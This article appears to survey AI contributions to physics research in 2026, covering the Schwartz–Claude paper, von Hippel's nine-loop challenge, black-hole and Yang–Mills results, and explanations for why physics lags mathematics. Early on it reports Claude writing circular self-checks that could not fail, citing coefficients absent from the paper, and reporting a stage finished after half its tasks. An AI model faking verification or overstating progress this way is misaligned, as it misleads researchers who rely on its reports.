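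The most serious mistake was in the formula that splits the calculation into separate factors. Claude had copied this formula from a different physical system, and everything else in the paper depended on it. Finding the mistake took expertise, and even Schwartz missed it at first and needed hours to confirm it. He then gave Claude one short instruction saying which factor to derive again, and Claude fixed the formula and redid the calculation.

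Claude's own checks were little help. It wrote "verification" documents that included coefficients found nowhere in the paper. In one test, it compared two results that should agree only under certain conditions, using a formula of the form

full result = simple result × correction factor

with the factor set to 1. The two sides then agree whatever the physics, so the test couldn't fail. Agents in FrontierPhysics were still making circular checks like this in late 2026.

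Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations. They caught some errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude couldn't. But in a few places all three models missed the same terms. For example, none of them could account for a stray log(4π), which comes from the convention physicists use to remove infinities.

The paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone, so the work went roughly six to eleven times faster. He considers the result a real contribution, with a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Opus 4.5 is now a year old, and newer models may no longer have some of its clumsier failings, such as reporting that a stage was finished after 7 of its 14 tasks. Schwartz thought that models were already creative enough but lacked taste, by which he means a sense of which ideas are worth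 pursuing.

Schwartz met the same difficulty after letting Claude look for problems that suited it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that grew out of that search. Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first the links it drew were often technically correct but of little scientific interest, and specialists had to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

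### Where AI has succeeded in physics

AI solved open physics problems in 2026, but mostly ones that someone had already made precise. In August, Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former physicist, publicly named several unsolved problems from his old field. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation it required. He thought a problem that needed new ideas would be a poor test, because nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until someone finds it.

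Anthropic solved one of his problems within about a month. The problem concerns an amplitude, which physicists use to calculate how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. They compute amplitudes as a series of increasingly fine corrections, called loops. Claude reached the ninth loop in a simplified theory related to the ones that describe real particles.

Von Hippel had expected this to require a new technique, but the known recipe was enough. In *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026), he puts the cost at about $1,000 and notes that another group got most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI. (Anthropic paid him for the guest post, though he kept control of his opinions.)

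In another success, Claude supplied an idea that helped solve a problem about jamming, the sudden change by which a fluid, or a box full of floating balls, becomes rigid while staying disordered. Giorgio Parisi, a Nobel laureate, and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck on the problem for ten years, according to Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*. Claude's first proof had many errors, but its approach was promising, Gayoung Lee (2026) reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say*. The two physicists followed that approach to a surprisingly simple solution.

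In November the AI companies turned to more famous questions. Anthropic's *Claude solves two open problems in the physics of black holes* (2026) announced two results by Claude Fable 5.2. One goes back to 1983, when Stephen Hawking and Don Page studied a theoretical universe filled with hot gas and found that, above a critical temperature, it turns into one with a black hole. Physicists can study the same change in a quantum theory without gravity. According to Huxiu, they had known since 2003 which calculation in that theory would show whether the change is sudden or gradual, but it was so laborious that nobody had finished it.

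The answer depends on the sign of one number. In a simplified form, the system settles at the value of u that makes

F = au² + bu⁴ + u⁶

as small as possible, where a falls as the temperature rises. If b = 1, u stays at zero until a reaches zero and then grows smoothly. If b = −1, u jumps from 0 to about 0.71 when a falls to 0.25. Claude found that the change is sudden.

Several copies of Claude worked out each step independently and compared results. That catches careless mistakes, but copies of one model can share a misunderstanding, as even three different models did with log(4π). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Credits Claude Fable 5.2 for Weak-Coupling Physics Result* (2026) points out that the preprint of 7 November names only an internal Claude research model, so there is some doubt about which model did the work. The calculation applies where the particles interact weakly.

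The other result sets a limit on the mass of the lightest black hole in a simplified universe with two dimensions of space. Claude used a method from the study of how densely spheres can be packed, found the exact limit and proved that it couldn't be lowered. The proof passed Lean's check. Anthropic acknowledges that neither result directly describes our universe.

OpenAI had meanwhile proved that pure Yang–Mills theory exists in four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists have used theories of this type for decades to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, but nobody had shown that the equations define a consistent mathematical theory. OpenAI at first withheld the 1,147-page written proof and had a committee led by a Nobel laureate vouch for the result. On 10 November the committee released the Lean code, which had passed the checker, and admitted that it didn't fully understand the proof.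 Critics objected that the official description of the prize problem excludes the weaker kind of existence that OpenAI proved. The dispute is over whether the theorem meets the terms of the prize, which can't be checked in Lean.

Many physicists were unmoved because experiments at particle accelerators had convinced them of the theory long ago. Engineers likewise relied on the Navier–Stokes equations for generations before anyone knew whether their solutions could blow up. Both problems come from physics and became famous as mathematics problems because only a proof could settle them.

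On 25 November a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI published a paper proposing a way to combine gravity with quantum mechanics, including a calculation of the entropy of black holes. He had developed parts of it with GPT-6 Astra over several months, using about 400 million tokens. Two days later, Antipov (2026) reported in *GPT-6 против Claude* that another physicist was disputing it. According to Huxiu, critics found that the paper postponed or assumed the hardest steps, such as showing that the theory has the symmetries of Einstein's. The paper may still turn out to be valuable, but no proof can settle the matter, so specialists will have to argue it through point by point.

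### Why physics has lagged behind

Physicists and commentators offer several explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Where AI should succeed first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics lacks a fast checker | Problems whose answers a program can check | Regular success without a checker or expert |
| Physics needs experiments | Problems that need no new data | Little progress on such problems |
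| Its questions are vague | Problems that someone has made precise | Repeated failure on precise problems |
| Laboratories have spent less on it | Wherever they spend most | Heavy spending with little to show for it |

A fast checker helps because agents can make thousands of attempts and keep the few that pass. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. Lean can quickly reject the other 999, but if a physicist needs three hours to find the flaw in each, checking them all would take about 3,000 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work. Physicists are already short of time to read. Huxiu reports that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics from January to October were about 30% higher than a year earlier, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%.

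The November results fit this explanation, but they fit the one about vague questions equally well, because a statement has to be precise before Lean can check a proof of it. The jamming problem helps separate the two explanations, because it was precise but no program was checking the proof. Claude produced a good idea surrounded by errors that experts had to remove. This suggests that the problem was the lack of a checker, though it is only one case, from the first half of the year.

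Vague questions probably matter more in quantum gravity. Daniel Harlow, an MIT physicist quoted by Huxiu, says that most of the work in his field is deciding what to do, and that he may have done 95% of the work by the time he can start calculating. An agent that does the remaining 5% instantly would save him very little time. People had also decided what to do for most of AI's successes in physics. Von Hippel picked the nine-loop problem, and physicists had listed the steps of the black-hole calculation in 2003.

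The need for experiments only partly explains AI's slow progress in physics. It does limit work on quantum gravity, where, according to Huxiu, observing quantum effects directly would take a machine about 10¹⁵ times as powerful as the Large Hadron Collider. But this holds back human physicists as much as AI, and it can't explain slow progress where measurements are plentiful. Physicists have studied high-temperature superconductors in the laboratory since 1986 and still have no agreed theory of them. If missing data were the main obstacle, AI should be doing well on this problem.

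Waiting for experiments can also delay recognition of a good idea in physics. Theorists proposed the Higgs particle in 1964, and physicists found it in 2012. If an AI system had an equally good idea in 2026, nobody could count it as a breakthrough yet, whereas a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would count as soon as a checker accepted it.

Von Hippel compares the two cases with known costs, $1,000 for the nine-loop calculation and $15 million for Navier–Stokes, which is 15,000 times as much. Anthropic met his challenge so quickly that it suggests other physics problems with a known method could be solved if someone paid for the work. The Yale-led trial would be evidence against spending as the explanation if the agents had the same budget for physics as for mathematics, but the team doesn't give the budgets.

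Some physicists think that AI in physics is only six to twelve months behind AI in mathematics. If they are right, a physics result comparable to the Navier–Stokes solution of September 2026 should arrive between March and September 2027. A result on a problem that people had already made precise would provide little evidence about whether agents had learned to choose problems for themselves.
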